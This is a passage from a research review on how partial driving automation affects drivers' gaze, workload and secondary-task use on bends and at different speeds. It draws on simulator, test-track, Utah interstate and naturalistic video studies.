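Vision researchers have studied which part of the road drivers look at in sharper bends, mostly without a secondary task. This work is indirectly relevant to distraction, because drivers who no longer have to steer could look at a screen as easily as further up the road.

In *Looking at the Road When Driving Around Bends* (Schnebelen, Lappi and colleagues, 2019), 18 people drove a rural road in a simulator six times, with and without automatic steering at 60, 75 and 90 km/h. Cruise control held the speed in every drive, so the two modes differed only in whether the driver steered. The researchers worked out where drivers usually look when steering, one to two seconds ahead of the car, and measured how often they looked well beyond that point towards the exit of the bend.

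On the straight before the bend, drivers looked beyond the usual point 8.4 per cent of the time when they steered and 17.7 per cent when the car steered. In the bend itself, the figures were 4.5 and 32.3 per cent. Automatic steering raised the share by about 9 percentage points before the bend and 28 within it. Steering through a sharp bend evidently leaves drivers little attention to spare, and lane centring frees much of their attention. This is the best simulator evidence for the premise of the steering-relief argument. But these drivers had no other task and mostly used the freed attention to look further along the road, which may help them to spot hazards. Drivers with a message to read might read it instead of watching the road.

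Mars and Navarro (2012), in *Where We Look When We Drive*, had earlier found a similar shift towards looking further ahead. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, found a much smaller shift. They replayed each driver's own steering, so that the view through the windscreen was the same in manual and automated driving. On a track with 25 m bends at 8 m/s (29 km/h), drivers looked 2.0 seconds ahead when they steered and about 2.2 seconds ahead when the car steered. Their eyes moved in much the same way in both cases, fixing on a point on the road, following it towards the car and then jumping to a new one.

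The experiments' set-ups may explain why their results differ so much. Mole and colleagues asked drivers to keep their hands on the wheel as if steering, ready to take over, and switched between manual and automated driving every half lap. Their simulated world contained only a grassy plain with white lines. Drivers who expect to steer again within seconds have good reason to keep watching the road as they would when steering. Lane centring can stay on for much longer in everyday use, so the conditions in Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment were somewhat more realistic, although their drives were short too.

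Bosurgi, Pellegrino and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Driver Workload Dynamics and Road Safety Risks*, found that on curves, full automation reduced both drivers' looks at the nearby road, which guide steering, and their looks further ahead, which anticipate the road. After drivers took back control, their behaviour only partly returned to what it had been. The drop in looks at the nearby road agrees with Schnebelen and colleagues' findings, but the drop in anticipatory looks contradicts them. Drivers have less to do under full automation than with a system that needs constant supervision, so these drivers may have had less reason to watch the road.

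In *Effects of Road Geometry and Driving Automation on Pupil Diameter* (2026), the same group, Bosurgi, Pellegrino and colleagues, tested whether automation makes curves less demanding. They had 39 people drive a simulated rural road with easy and sharp curves and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Pupil size varied with the sharpness of the curves but not significantly with automation, even when the researchers compared the same stretch of road driven with and without it.

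This fits poorly with the steering-relief argument if relief means less mental effort overall. Other measures give mixed results. Average heart rate fell in Carsten and colleagues' second drive, from 83 to 78 beats a minute with ACC and from 81 to 74 with lane centring, but people may also have relaxed because they had driven the road before. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, pooled earlier experiments and found no significant reduction in workload with partial automation. In the Toronto experiments, drivers without a secondary task rated their workload about the same with and without automation, while drivers with the task rated it lower with automation. Automation may do little to reduce the effort of driving itself and mainly make it easier to do something else at the same time. Measuring pupil size in drivers with no secondary task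 would not detect that benefit.

### Speed and the choice to use automation

Simulator experiments provide less evidence about speed than about curves, because researchers usually hold speed constant to keep the conditions comparable. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* compared manual driving with partial automation on a straight highway at 100 km/h. *Mind the road* compared the two modes at 80 km/h. Because each experiment used only one speed, neither could test whether the effect of automation depends on speed.

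Schnebelen and colleagues compared manual and automatic steering at 60, 75 and 90 km/h. Drivers switched their gaze between the near road and the bend exit more often at higher speeds, but the researchers found no significant interaction between speed and automatic steering, either before the bends or within them. With only 18 drivers, the experiment could have missed a sizeable interaction. The two higher speeds also exceeded what cars on sale would do in these bends, because partial automation is limited to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². The bends had a radius of 100 m, so they required 2.8 m/s² at 60 km/h, 4.3 at 75 and 6.3 at 90. No published simulator experiment appears to have varied both speed and radius while drivers with partial automation did a visual secondary task.

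A study of a different kind of driving demand has already used the design that such an experiment needs. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive a simulated city street at 30 mph, by day and after dark, manually and with partial automation. Every person drove in all four conditions, in a balanced order, so differences between people could not be mistaken for effects of automation. The researchers had calculated beforehand that 36 drivers would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. When driving manually, most people reacted before a potential hazard became a real one, whereas with automation they tended to wait until it did. Replacing daylight and darkness with two speeds, or two curve radii, and adding a secondary task would test the interaction far better than the Toronto data can.

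In all the experiments above, the researchers decided when the automation should be on. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, instead let 29 drivers switch ACC on and off as they liked. Each person completed six drives through a small town and then along a highway, in light traffic, heavier traffic, or heavier traffic with three sets of roadworks. In half of the drives, they also had to add two-digit numbers aloud.

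Drivers used ACC for about 52 per cent of the time in light traffic and about 42 per cent with heavier traffic and roadworks. Heavier traffic without roadworks lowered use slightly, but not significantly. The arithmetic task made no significant difference. Drivers said they avoided ACC in town and wherever they would have to brake often. This is tactical self-regulation of automation use, since drivers took back control when the road became more demanding. An experiment that requires them to keep ACC on would miss this response, and might then exaggerate how much distraction automation causes on difficult roads.

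The result may not carry over fully to real cars, because the simulated ACC was unusual. While it was active, pressing the brake pedal neither slowed the car nor switched the system off. Drivers had to use a button instead, which would make them reluctant to use ACC in dense traffic. This ACC also slowed automatically for bends, so Halin and colleagues' study can't show whether bends discourage drivers from using an ordinary system that holds its speed. Adding numbers occupies the mind but not the eyes, so we can infer little from its lack of effect about texting or using a touchscreen.

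### What a simulator leaves out

Simulators allow researchers to stage events that would be unethical on a public road. Paula and colleagues first drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla with partial automation on a winding country road and found that the cars could drift over the centre line in tight bends and warn the driver only afterwards. They then reproduced this in a simulator with 32 drivers and oncoming traffic. None of the drivers stayed in lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. They had no secondary task, so a driver looking at a screen would probably have done no better.

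Drivers can't be hurt in a simulator, and this may matter more on curves than in other parts of driving. On a real bend, the risk of injury gives drivers a reason to look up that the Toronto volunteers lacked. The volunteers also had a financial reason to look at the secondary task, since the researchers offered up to $8 extra depending on how well they did at both that task and driving. Everyone received the full bonus, but they didn't know while driving that they would.

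Many simulators, including those in the Toronto, Schnebelen and Mole experiments, are also fixed-base, so drivers see a bend but don't feel the sideways push. Carsten and colleagues, whose simulator moved, cite evidence that people steer less accurately without motion and have to pay more attention to the car's direction. Manual driving on bends may therefore be harder in a fixed simulator than on the road, and lane centring would then relieve drivers of more work than it does in a real car. The missing push could also affect automated driving, because a driver reading a screen in a real car can feel a bend begin and look up, but in a fixed simulator can only notice the bend by seeing it. Both effects would tend to make automation look more distracting on bends than it is.

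The Toronto drivers spent about 20 minutes in the experimental drives, and few had used ACC or lane centring before. Owners, by contrast, have months to become complacent or to learn which bends their car handles badly. As He and Donmez point out, experience with the systems could change behaviour in either direction.

Data from real cars provide a rough check on the size of the effect. In a test fleet, Ebel and colleagues found that the mean glance at the touchscreen was 20 per cent longer with partial automation than in manual driving. In the Toronto model, the median glance on straight roads increased by about 18 per cent for experienced drivers, from 1.05 to 1.24 seconds, and roughly doubled for novices, from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. The tasks and statistics differ, so the agreement for experienced drivers may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that the simulator greatly inflated the length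 of their typical glance. It is much less certain that novices would look away for that long in real traffic.

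## Experiments on public roads

On a real motorway, a driver who looks away can crash, and traffic varies from one journey to the next. Researchers can keep some control by fixing the route, telling drivers when to use the automation or giving them a task. Most of the experiments below used cars built between about 2015 and 2020, and several of the riskier ones took place on closed tracks.

### Secondary tasks at different speeds

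Naujoks, Purucker and Neukum (2016) came closest to testing whether the effect of automation depends on speed. People drove a Mercedes-Benz E-Class in congested traffic manually, with ACC alone, and with ACC plus steering assistance, and they could do secondary tasks while driving. *Automated driving reduces perceived workload* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) reports that drivers in this experiment who already knew ACC did more secondary tasks with automation than without it, but only in congestion slower than 60 km/h, and that drivers new to ACC showed no such increase.

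This fits the argument that ACC saves drivers the most work in a queue. But a car travelling at 50 km/h on a motorway is nearly always in a queue, so the result may be due to queues rather than speed.

Experience with automation also affected drivers' glances in a road study of the Volvo S90 by Solís-Marcos, Ahlström and Kircher (2018), which Stapel and colleagues review. Owners with an average of four and a half months' practice looked at a visual task for longer with automation than without it, while newcomers' glances stayed the same. The Toronto simulator volunteers were also mostly newcomers, yet automation lengthened the novice drivers' glances considerably. Perhaps people relax within minutes in a simulator but need months of practice to do so on a real road.

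Only one of these experiments deliberately set the speed. Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) put 14 people in a Toyota that drove itself along a straight, empty track at 30 or 50 km/h (*Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*). In one task, a phone showed colour names, each written in a different colour from the one it named, and the driver had to say the colour of the lettering. In another, the driver typed a text backwards.

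| Task | Average look at 30 km/h | Average look at 50 km/h | Distance covered at 30 km/h | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming colours | 4.4 s | 2.1 s | 36 m | 29 m |
| Typing backwards | 4.7 s | 3.5 s | 39 m | 49 m |

Only the colour-naming difference was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.047). Drivers also looked up more often at 50 km/h in both tasks, although they did not report trusting the car less. People using automation evidently still take speed into account. However, nobody drove manually, so the experiment can't show whether automation lengthens glances more at one speed than at the other. The glances were unusually long, probably because the researchers assigned the tasks, the track was empty and a supervisor in the passenger seat could take over.

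Yang, Kuo and Lenné (2021) examined the longest glances away from the road, which averages obscure, in *Effects of Distraction in On-Road Level 2 Automated Driving*. Despite the title, the study took place on a test track, where 36 volunteers drove a Tesla Model S both manually and with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. They adjusted the temperature, sorted emails and chose music. The more distracting tasks produced a long tail of glances away from the road, some lasting more than 30 seconds, in which time a car covers over 400 metres even at 50 km/h. When an alarm signalled drivers to change lane immediately, having their eyes off the road delayed them more than having their hands off the wheel.

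In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues had 13 people in Germany read or type tongue-twisters on a phone while a lane-keeping system steered at 60 km/h on a closed road. The drivers looked up more often as the car approached a curve, which the researchers interpreted as concern about how the system would cope. If the reported 850 m is the curve's radius, it required a lateral acceleration of only 0.3 m/s². A bend that gentle takes little steering, so drivers probably looked up to see what was coming or to check on the system. But manual drivers also look up on bends, and without a manual drive for comparison, we can't tell whether automation made drivers do this more or less.

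### Two interstates in Utah

Researchers at the University of Utah have compared manual and assisted driving on two contrasting motorways near Salt Lake City, with funding from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety.

| | Interstate 15 | Interstate 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Course | Mostly straight | Winding |
| Terrain | Valley | Mountain climb |
| Lanes in each direction | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Traffic | Heavier | Lighter |
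| Average speed limit | 75 mph (121 km/h) | 60 mph (97 km/h) |

The researchers describe the bends and the climb in words, without radii or gradients.

The first study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020), involved 71 drivers and four cars from model years 2018 and 2019. Most of the drivers had little experience of partial automation. The study measured how much attention driving took up, mainly with the detection response task. An investigator sat beside the drivers, and they could not use their phones or do anything else distracting, so the study could not measure how often people choose to do secondary tasks.

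In the Utah version of this task, a small device taped to the driver's forearm vibrates every three to five seconds. The driver responds by pressing a button, worn on the index finger, against the steering wheel. A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the vibration starts counts as a hit, and a later one as a miss. The researchers compare average reaction times and hit rates between conditions. If something else takes up the driver's attention, the driver responds more slowly and misses more vibrations. In a later Utah experiment, drivers took 354 milliseconds on average to respond in a parked car and 450 while driving.

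Slow responses on the task don't show what is taking up a driver's attention, which could be a text message or close monitoring of the lane centring. Studies of distraction usually treat slow responses as a bad sign. The Utah researchers had banned phones, so they treated slow responses as a sign of attention to driving. However, drowsiness or daydreaming, which a phone ban doesn't prevent, could also slow responses.

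In the 2020 study, drivers responded to vibrations more slowly and missed more of them with automation than without it. The researchers concluded that supervising the system took more attention than driving manually. Drivers also seemed to pay more attention on the winding road. Of these new users, 65 per cent said they were not comfortable handing control to the system on curvy and hilly roads, and 54 per cent said the same of heavy traffic.

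### Before and after six weeks of use

New users might watch the system closely only because it is new. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*. They tested 30 people who had never used partial automation, lent them the cars for six to eight weeks of commuting, and then tested them again. In each session, everyone drove both interstates with and without automation, in varying order. The table shows average reaction times in the detection response task.

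| Road | Session | Manual | Automated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15 (straight) | Before | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| I-15 (straight) | After | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| I-80 (winding) | Before | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| I-80 (winding) | After | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

At first, automation slowed responses by about the same amount on both roads. After weeks of practice, the slowing had more than halved on the straight road but hardly changed on the winding one. Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers came to pay less attention to assisted driving, at least on the easier road. Even there, drivers responded more slowly with automation than without it, which on the researchers' interpretation means that practised users were giving assisted driving slightly more attention than manual driving.

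Faster responses could also mean that the drivers had become better at supervising the system and needed less attention to do it equally well. The detection response task can't show whether this happened or the drivers were supervising less carefully.

Averaged over the two sessions, automation slowed responses by 46 milliseconds on the winding road and 32 milliseconds on the straight road. If automation mainly relieved drivers of steering, it should have freed more attention on the winding road, so the result fits wariness better than steering relief. Another possible explanation is that most of the drivers commuted on roads more like I-15 and had less practice with automation on mountain bends.

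The statistical evidence for this pattern is weaker than the published figures suggest. The three-way interaction between automation, road and session had a p-value of 0.02. The model used some 56,000 button presses and allowed each driver a different average response speed, but it assumed that automation slowed everyone's responses equally. People differ in how they respond to automation, and thousands of presses from one person provide little information about its effect on others. A model that allowed for these differences would probably have given a larger p-value. The share of hits showed no significant interactions.

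The researchers also recorded brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. They corrected the recording for blinks, cut it into one-second pieces, and used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of the waves at each frequency. The relevant frequency bands were theta and alpha. Theta waves, at 4 to 8 cycles a second, grow stronger at the front of the head with mental effort. Alpha waves, at 8 to 12 cycles a second, grow weaker towards the back of the head when a person is visually engaged, and much stronger when the eyes close.

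Automation had no significant effect on alpha or theta power, whereas the 2020 study had found weaker alpha waves with automation. The new alpha result is weak evidence because alpha power did not reliably distinguish driving from sitting in a parked car. It averaged 1.7 units on the road and 2.0 while parked with eyes open, which was not a significant difference. Theta power did distinguish the two, at 3.1 on the road and 2.0 while parked, so the lack of an automation effect on theta is more informative. Together with Vasta and Biondi's pooled results, the theta result suggests that partial automation does not make driving much less effortful.

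### A similar contrast on Dutch motorways

Stapel and colleagues found a similar pattern with 16 people in a Tesla Model S, half of them Tesla owners and half new to automation. The participants drove on the busy Amsterdam ring, which has an exit or entry about every kilometre, and on a quiet, straight motorway. The detection response task used a tone instead of a vibration. Automation slowed responses by 64 milliseconds on the ring and 13 on the quiet road, although the difference between the two effects was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065).

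The six owners with usable data responded 57 milliseconds more slowly with automation on the ring but 7 milliseconds faster on the quiet road. As in Utah, automation seemed to take up little or no extra attention when practised users were on an easy road, though six people are too few to establish this. Speed can't explain the difference between the roads, because the cars averaged between 87 and 90 km/h on both, with and without automation. Bends probably can't either, because the researchers chose the ring for its traffic and junctions. Curves themselves may therefore have had little to do with why automation was more demanding on I-80.

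Stapel and colleagues doubt that drowsiness explains the slower responses. Drivers did not report feeling sleepier with automation, responses did not get slower as the drives went on, and the slowing was larger on the more stimulating road.

The owners did not notice the extra load. They rated their workload 23 points lower with automation on a 0-to-100 questionnaire, but their reaction times suggested that it was no lower overall. The newcomers felt little difference. Drivers who think they have attention to spare may be more inclined to use a phone, which could help explain why experienced users did more secondary tasks in Naujoks and colleagues' study.

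### One day a week without automation

Between the two Utah sessions, cameras recorded the 30 drivers on their way to and from work. On one randomly chosen day each week, the drivers were told not to use automation. Analysts compared that day with another day from the same week, in similar weather, when drivers could use automation as they liked. The analysts first coded the drivers' behaviour with tape over the part of the screen that showed whether automation was on, so that this could not influence their coding. They coded 297 hours of motorway driving in all.

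When they had the choice, drivers used automation more than 70 per cent of the time, with individuals ranging from 25 to 99 per cent. Their use did not change significantly over the weeks. They used it less in harder conditions, which the analysts judged by counting problems such as slow traffic, bad weather and roadworks. The analysts did not count bends, so the result can't show whether drivers avoided using automation on curves.

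The comparison days allow the effect of automation on secondary tasks to be estimated in two ways.

| Activity | Automation compared with manual driving by choice | Automation compared with automation-free days |
|---|---|---|
| All secondary tasks together | More | No significant difference |
| Text messaging | More | No significant difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |

Manual driving when automation was available is a poor comparison for automated driving, since drivers may put the phone away on the same difficult stretches where they switch the system off. The days without automation avoid most of this bias, but some remains because they include the difficult stretches that automated driving largely leaves out. This should make automation look more distracting than it is, yet only radio listening increased significantly. Comparing all driving on days with automation available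 to all driving on days without it would have removed this bias.

Drivers handled their phones more as the weeks passed, including on days without automation, so they may simply have been getting used to the car or the cameras. Texting was rare in the first week and much more common afterwards, which would make sense if drivers were on their best behaviour at first.

System warnings also became more frequent. Some drivers received nearly two a minute, considered them a nuisance and silenced them by touching the wheel. In all but one driver's car, the warnings depended on force applied to the steering wheel, so the increase shows that drivers became more casual about holding the wheel, but not that they looked away more.

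### Why the Utah findings look mild

Most video studies give more cause for concern. Strayer and colleagues cite a Virginia Tech analysis in which drivers were up to 50 per cent more likely to do secondary tasks with partial automation. However, *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) reports that another Virginia Tech study, with 120 drivers, found no difference. The studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT, such as *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, gave drivers no automation-free days.

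The choice of comparison is probably the main reason for the difference. The 30 people in the Utah study also texted more with automation than when they chose to drive manually, so a study of only their ordinary commuting would have found the usual increase in texting.

The result may also depend on what counts as a secondary task. The Utah total combined texting, calls, navigation, video and listening to the radio. Drivers can listen to the radio for a whole journey without looking away from the road, so radio listening could easily hide a change in texting. Eating, drinking and reaching for things were counted separately, as fidgeting. The analysts did not measure how long drivers looked away, so drivers may have done the same tasks with longer glances.

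Instructions and training may have made the drivers more careful. They had clean recent driving records, took an online defensive driving course and received an hour and a half of training on the car. To test the influence of training, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave 96 people either a modest or an ambitious account of what a car's steering system could do, regardless of which version of the system the car had. On public roads, drivers who had heard the ambitious account were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, even when their car had the less capable system. Owners who learn about their cars from advertisements or online videos may well behave less cautiously than the Utah volunteers.

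The same experiment supports the idea that failures make drivers wary. Partway through a later test-track drive, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view. Afterwards, drivers looked at the road more while texting or watching a video. Every driver experienced one of these events, so there was no comparison group to show how much behaviour would have changed anyway.

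The interstate tests may have produced mild results because drivers behaved differently with an investigator in the car. Being watched is a weaker explanation for the commuting results, because drivers in other video studies also know about the cameras.

The Utah drivers' survey answers were less reassuring than the video. They reported doing more things unrelated to driving when the automation was on, and becoming more comfortable letting their minds wander. They may have been thinking of the days when they chose to use it, in which case the survey answers are consistent with the video. But with 30 drivers and one pair of days a week, the video data could also have been too limited to show a real increase in texting.

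### Separating curves and speed from the type of road

Road type can't be used as a measure of curvature in any of these experiments. I-80 differs from I-15 in its bends, gradient, lanes, traffic and speed limit. Drivers responded about 12 milliseconds more slowly on I-80 even though it had lighter traffic and a lower speed limit. The bends and the climb are plausible reasons, but the comparison can't separate their effects from each other or from the effect of the narrower road. Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023), in *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality on Drivers' Automation Use*, also compared types of road, but they studied drivers' willingness to use Autopilot rather than their behaviour while it was on.

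The Utah data might still be enough to answer the question about curves. At 60 mph, a vibration every three to five seconds means one every 80 to 130 metres, often enough to sample bends and straights separately. The drivers received about 30,000 vibrations on I-80 over the two sessions. If the researchers recorded the car's position at each vibration, they could match every response to the radius of the road at that point and compare bends with straights on the same motorway. Stapel and colleagues analysed lane changes in a similar way and found that drivers responded about a quarter of a second more slowly during them. A five-minute average would have hidden this brief rise in demand.

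Speed is harder to vary on public roads because speed limits and other traffic constrain it, and researchers can't ask people to drive dangerously fast while reading a phone. Researchers comparing manual with assisted driving also have good reason to keep speed the same. On the quiet Dutch motorway, most drivers ended up behind a lorry at about 85 km/h, which made the drives easier to compare but made it impossible to study the effect of speed. The experiments that captured different speeds used congestion, as Naujoks and colleagues did, or an empty track at 30 and 50 km/h.

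In a modest test, drivers could still cover the same quiet stretch of motorway at 90 and 110 km/h, both manually and with automation, while doing an easy task such as changing the radio station. Both speeds are ordinary and legal on many motorways, and ACC would hold the chosen speed during the assisted drives. The researchers would have to discard data from any stretch where a slower vehicle held the car back.

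## Video studies of everyday driving

Naturalistic studies film drivers for weeks or months to see how they behave with automation when researchers don't set the route, speed or task. Most found that drivers did more secondary tasks or looked away from the road more with partial automation on, although two early analyses of a fleet of borrowed cars did not. Only one of the studies below reports testing whether the effect depends on speed, and none measured road curvature.

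### More tasks with the systems on

The newest of these studies, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, May 2026), used four sets of recordings: one of drivers without Level 2 experience, two of experienced users, and one of drivers of Level 0 cars. Drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of their time, when partial automation was active than when it was available but inactive. Drivers new to Level 2 also took longer than experienced users over tasks on the centre console and instrument panel.

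The rise in frequency suggests that drivers were starting tasks they would otherwise have postponed or skipped, which is a change in tactical self-regulation.

"Available but inactive" means that the car could have run the systems but the driver had left them off. *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, by Klauer, Han and colleagues (2023), explains why Virginia Tech uses this baseline. Drivers use automation in particular conditions, so comparing it with all other driving would mix up the effects of the systems and the conditions. The baseline excludes stretches where the systems couldn't have run, but it still includes stretches where drivers chose to switch the systems off because traffic got difficult. The automation-free days in the Utah commuting study avoided most of the resulting bias. The Level 0 drivers in the 2026 study didn't have that choice, though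 they may differ from Level 2 drivers in other ways.

### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the study of 29 Boston-area drivers described earlier. Each driver borrowed one of two 2017 Volvo S90s for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the June 2017 update, which kept the automated steering on in more places. Group B drove between that update and the July 2018 one, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. Group C drove after both.

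The table shows the share of time drivers spent on tasks that need their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The odds ratios compare partial automation with manual driving.

| Group and weeks | Hours with partial automation | Time on tasks, manual | Time on tasks, partial automation | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) |
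| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

Groups A and B spent less time on these tasks with partial automation than without it in the first two weeks, and more in the last two. Group C spent about twice as much with it from the start. Only two of the six odds ratios are significantly above 1, and one of those is based on only about 36 minutes of partial automation use, the total for group B's ten drivers in the last two weeks. They spent 24.7 per cent of that time, or roughly nine minutes, on these tasks, nearly all of it on eating, grooming and similar activities. Such activities lasted 22 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 59, so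 a few long ones could account for much of the increase. The confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the usual methods of allowing for repeated observations of the same people work poorly with only ten people.

Group C supplies most of the data on partial automation. Its increase came from electronics, which took up 24 to 28 per cent of the time with partial automation and about 8 per cent without. This category includes holding a phone, which took up 9.0 per cent of group C's driving time across all modes, compared with 0.5 per cent for manipulating one. Drivers holding a phone may still have been watching the road, but Reagan and colleagues did not measure where they looked.

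Dividing the share of time by the average length of a task gives the number of tasks per hour. In the first two weeks, group C did about 55 tasks an hour in manual driving and 60 with partial automation. Nearly all the increase in time spent on tasks came from longer tasks, which averaged 19.0 seconds with partial automation and 9.9 without. In the last two weeks, tasks were longer and more frequent with partial automation, at about 69 an hour compared with 51 in manual driving. These results differ from the 2026 study's emphasis on frequency, perhaps because holding a phone can count as one very long task.

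ACC alone had no consistent effect. Group A drivers had significantly lower odds of doing a task when using ACC than when driving manually in both halves of the trial (odds ratios 0.73 and 0.60), but group B drivers had twice the odds in the second half. This agrees loosely with the simulator result that ACC alone changes drivers' behaviour less than automatic steering does.

Comparing the groups can't isolate the effect of the software updates, because researchers stressed the systems' limits when training groups A and B but their benefits when training group C, and they recruited group C by weekly motorway mileage. The best comparison is between A and B, who had the same training and recruitment. If failures on curves had been making group A wary, group B should have been less cautious from the start. Both groups did fewer tasks with partial automation at first, but four hours of use between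 them is far too little to settle the question. Volvo's representatives thought the updates had shortened the spells of driving with both hands off the wheel. In the last two weeks, these spells averaged 11.1 seconds in group A and 3.8 seconds in group C.

### Two sets of recordings, analysed many times

Much of the older evidence comes from two sets of recordings that Virginia Tech made in and around Washington, DC, between 2016 and 2018, so several of the published findings are not independent.

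Researchers collected one set of videos by lending 120 people a car with partial automation for four weeks each. The ten cars were Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes, Tesla and Volvo models from 2015 to 2017. For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018), Russell, Blanco and colleagues took 15-second samples of driving above 40 mph on roads with visible lane markings. Drivers were doing at least one secondary task in 66 per cent of samples with no systems on, 62 per cent with either steering or speed automated, and 60 per cent with both. After adjustment for traffic, weather, locality, type of car and the driver's age and gender, the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

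The apparent fall in tasks gives limited reassurance, because tasks needing eyes or hands probably did not become rarer. The most common task was talking to a passenger. Tasks that were only mental, such as conversation, appeared in 39.0 per cent of samples without automation and 31.7 per cent with both systems on, a larger drop than for all tasks together.

Recording only whether a task occurs in a 15-second sample also makes increases in task length hard to detect. Suppose tasks begin at a rate of λ per second, last d seconds on average and don't overlap. They occupy a share λd of driving time, but the average number that fall at least partly within a sample of w seconds is λ(d + w). If automation doubled the length of a task from 5 to 10 seconds without changing how often tasks began, their share of driving time would double. The number falling at least partly within a 15-second sample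 would rise by only a quarter, from 20λ to 25λ. Group C's longer tasks in the Volvo study would have looked like a small change by this measure.

Trip length can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. On trips averaging 2 hours 40 minutes, drivers had at least one system on in 85 per cent of samples and were doing a task in 78 per cent. On trips averaging 33 minutes, the figures were 71 and 61 per cent. Most of the extra tasks on long trips were conversations with passengers. Researchers who ignored trip length could wrongly attribute some of these tasks to automation.

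For the other set of recordings, Virginia Tech put cameras in 50 cars whose owners already used driver assistance. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) analysed 30 of these owners alongside the 120 borrowers. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published it, the owners' odds of doing any secondary task were 50 per cent higher with both systems on, and 80 per cent higher for tasks that needed eyes or hands. The owners also took longer and more frequent glances at things unrelated to driving. The borrowers, however, did more tasks and looked away more in manual driving.

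*Understanding the Impact of Technology*, a summary by the Virginia Tech institute that did the research, describes the experienced drivers as "almost two times as likely" to be distracted with the systems on. This seems to treat odds as probabilities. If they did visual or manual tasks in 30 per cent of samples without automation, 80 per cent higher odds would raise that to about 44 per cent, making them about one and a half times as likely to do such tasks.

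Dunn and colleagues suggest that borrowers were still in a novelty phase, learning and testing the systems, while owners had come to rely on them. This is plausible, but the researchers also sampled the two groups differently. For owners, they matched each assisted sample with an unassisted one from the same driver, at a similar speed and time of day and on the same day of the week. For borrowers, they took an unmatched sample from every period of use above 40 mph, so drivers who often switched the systems on and off counted for more. The borrowers had also received detailed training, and the owners had chosen to buy these cars.

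Later analyses of the same recordings found more signs of distraction. Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021) found that 19 of the owners spent more time looking away with the systems on. Anderson and colleagues found the same for 12 Tesla owners on surface streets, as did Klauer, Han and colleagues for 33 owners. *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, by Antin, Klauer and colleagues, compared the 82 borrowers who had used partial automation for more than three hours with 14 drivers aged 70 to 79 from a separate study.

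| Recordings | Analysis | Drivers | Findings with partial automation active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed cars | Russell and colleagues | 120 | No significant change in tasks or looking away |
| Borrowed cars | Dunn and colleagues | 120 | Fewer tasks and less looking away |
| Borrowed cars | Klauer, Han and colleagues | 82 | More high-risk tasks as hours of use increased |
| Borrowed cars | Antin and colleagues | 82, plus 14 older drivers | Longer glances in the first three hours |
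| Owners' cars | Dunn and colleagues | 30 | More tasks and longer glances |
| Owners' cars | Noble and colleagues | 19 | More time looking away |
| Owners' cars | Klauer, Han and colleagues | 33 | More time looking away |
| Owners' cars | Anderson and colleagues | 12 | More looking away, no significant change in tasks |

Evidence from other cars is consistent with the later rows. Anderson and colleagues cite Gaspar and Carney (2019) and a Tesla study by Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), which both found that drivers looked away from the road more with partial automation. The Tesla drivers also took their hands off the wheel far more than the Volvo drivers studied by Reagan and colleagues.

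The recordings contain too few crashes and near-crashes to show whether this inattention was dangerous. Russell and colleagues counted 71 such events among the borrowers and found no relationship with automation. Dunn and colleagues used 54 events from the same fleet and found a significantly higher rate with the systems on, but they found no significant increase among the owners. Secondary tasks did not significantly affect the rate in either group.

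### Changes over hours of use

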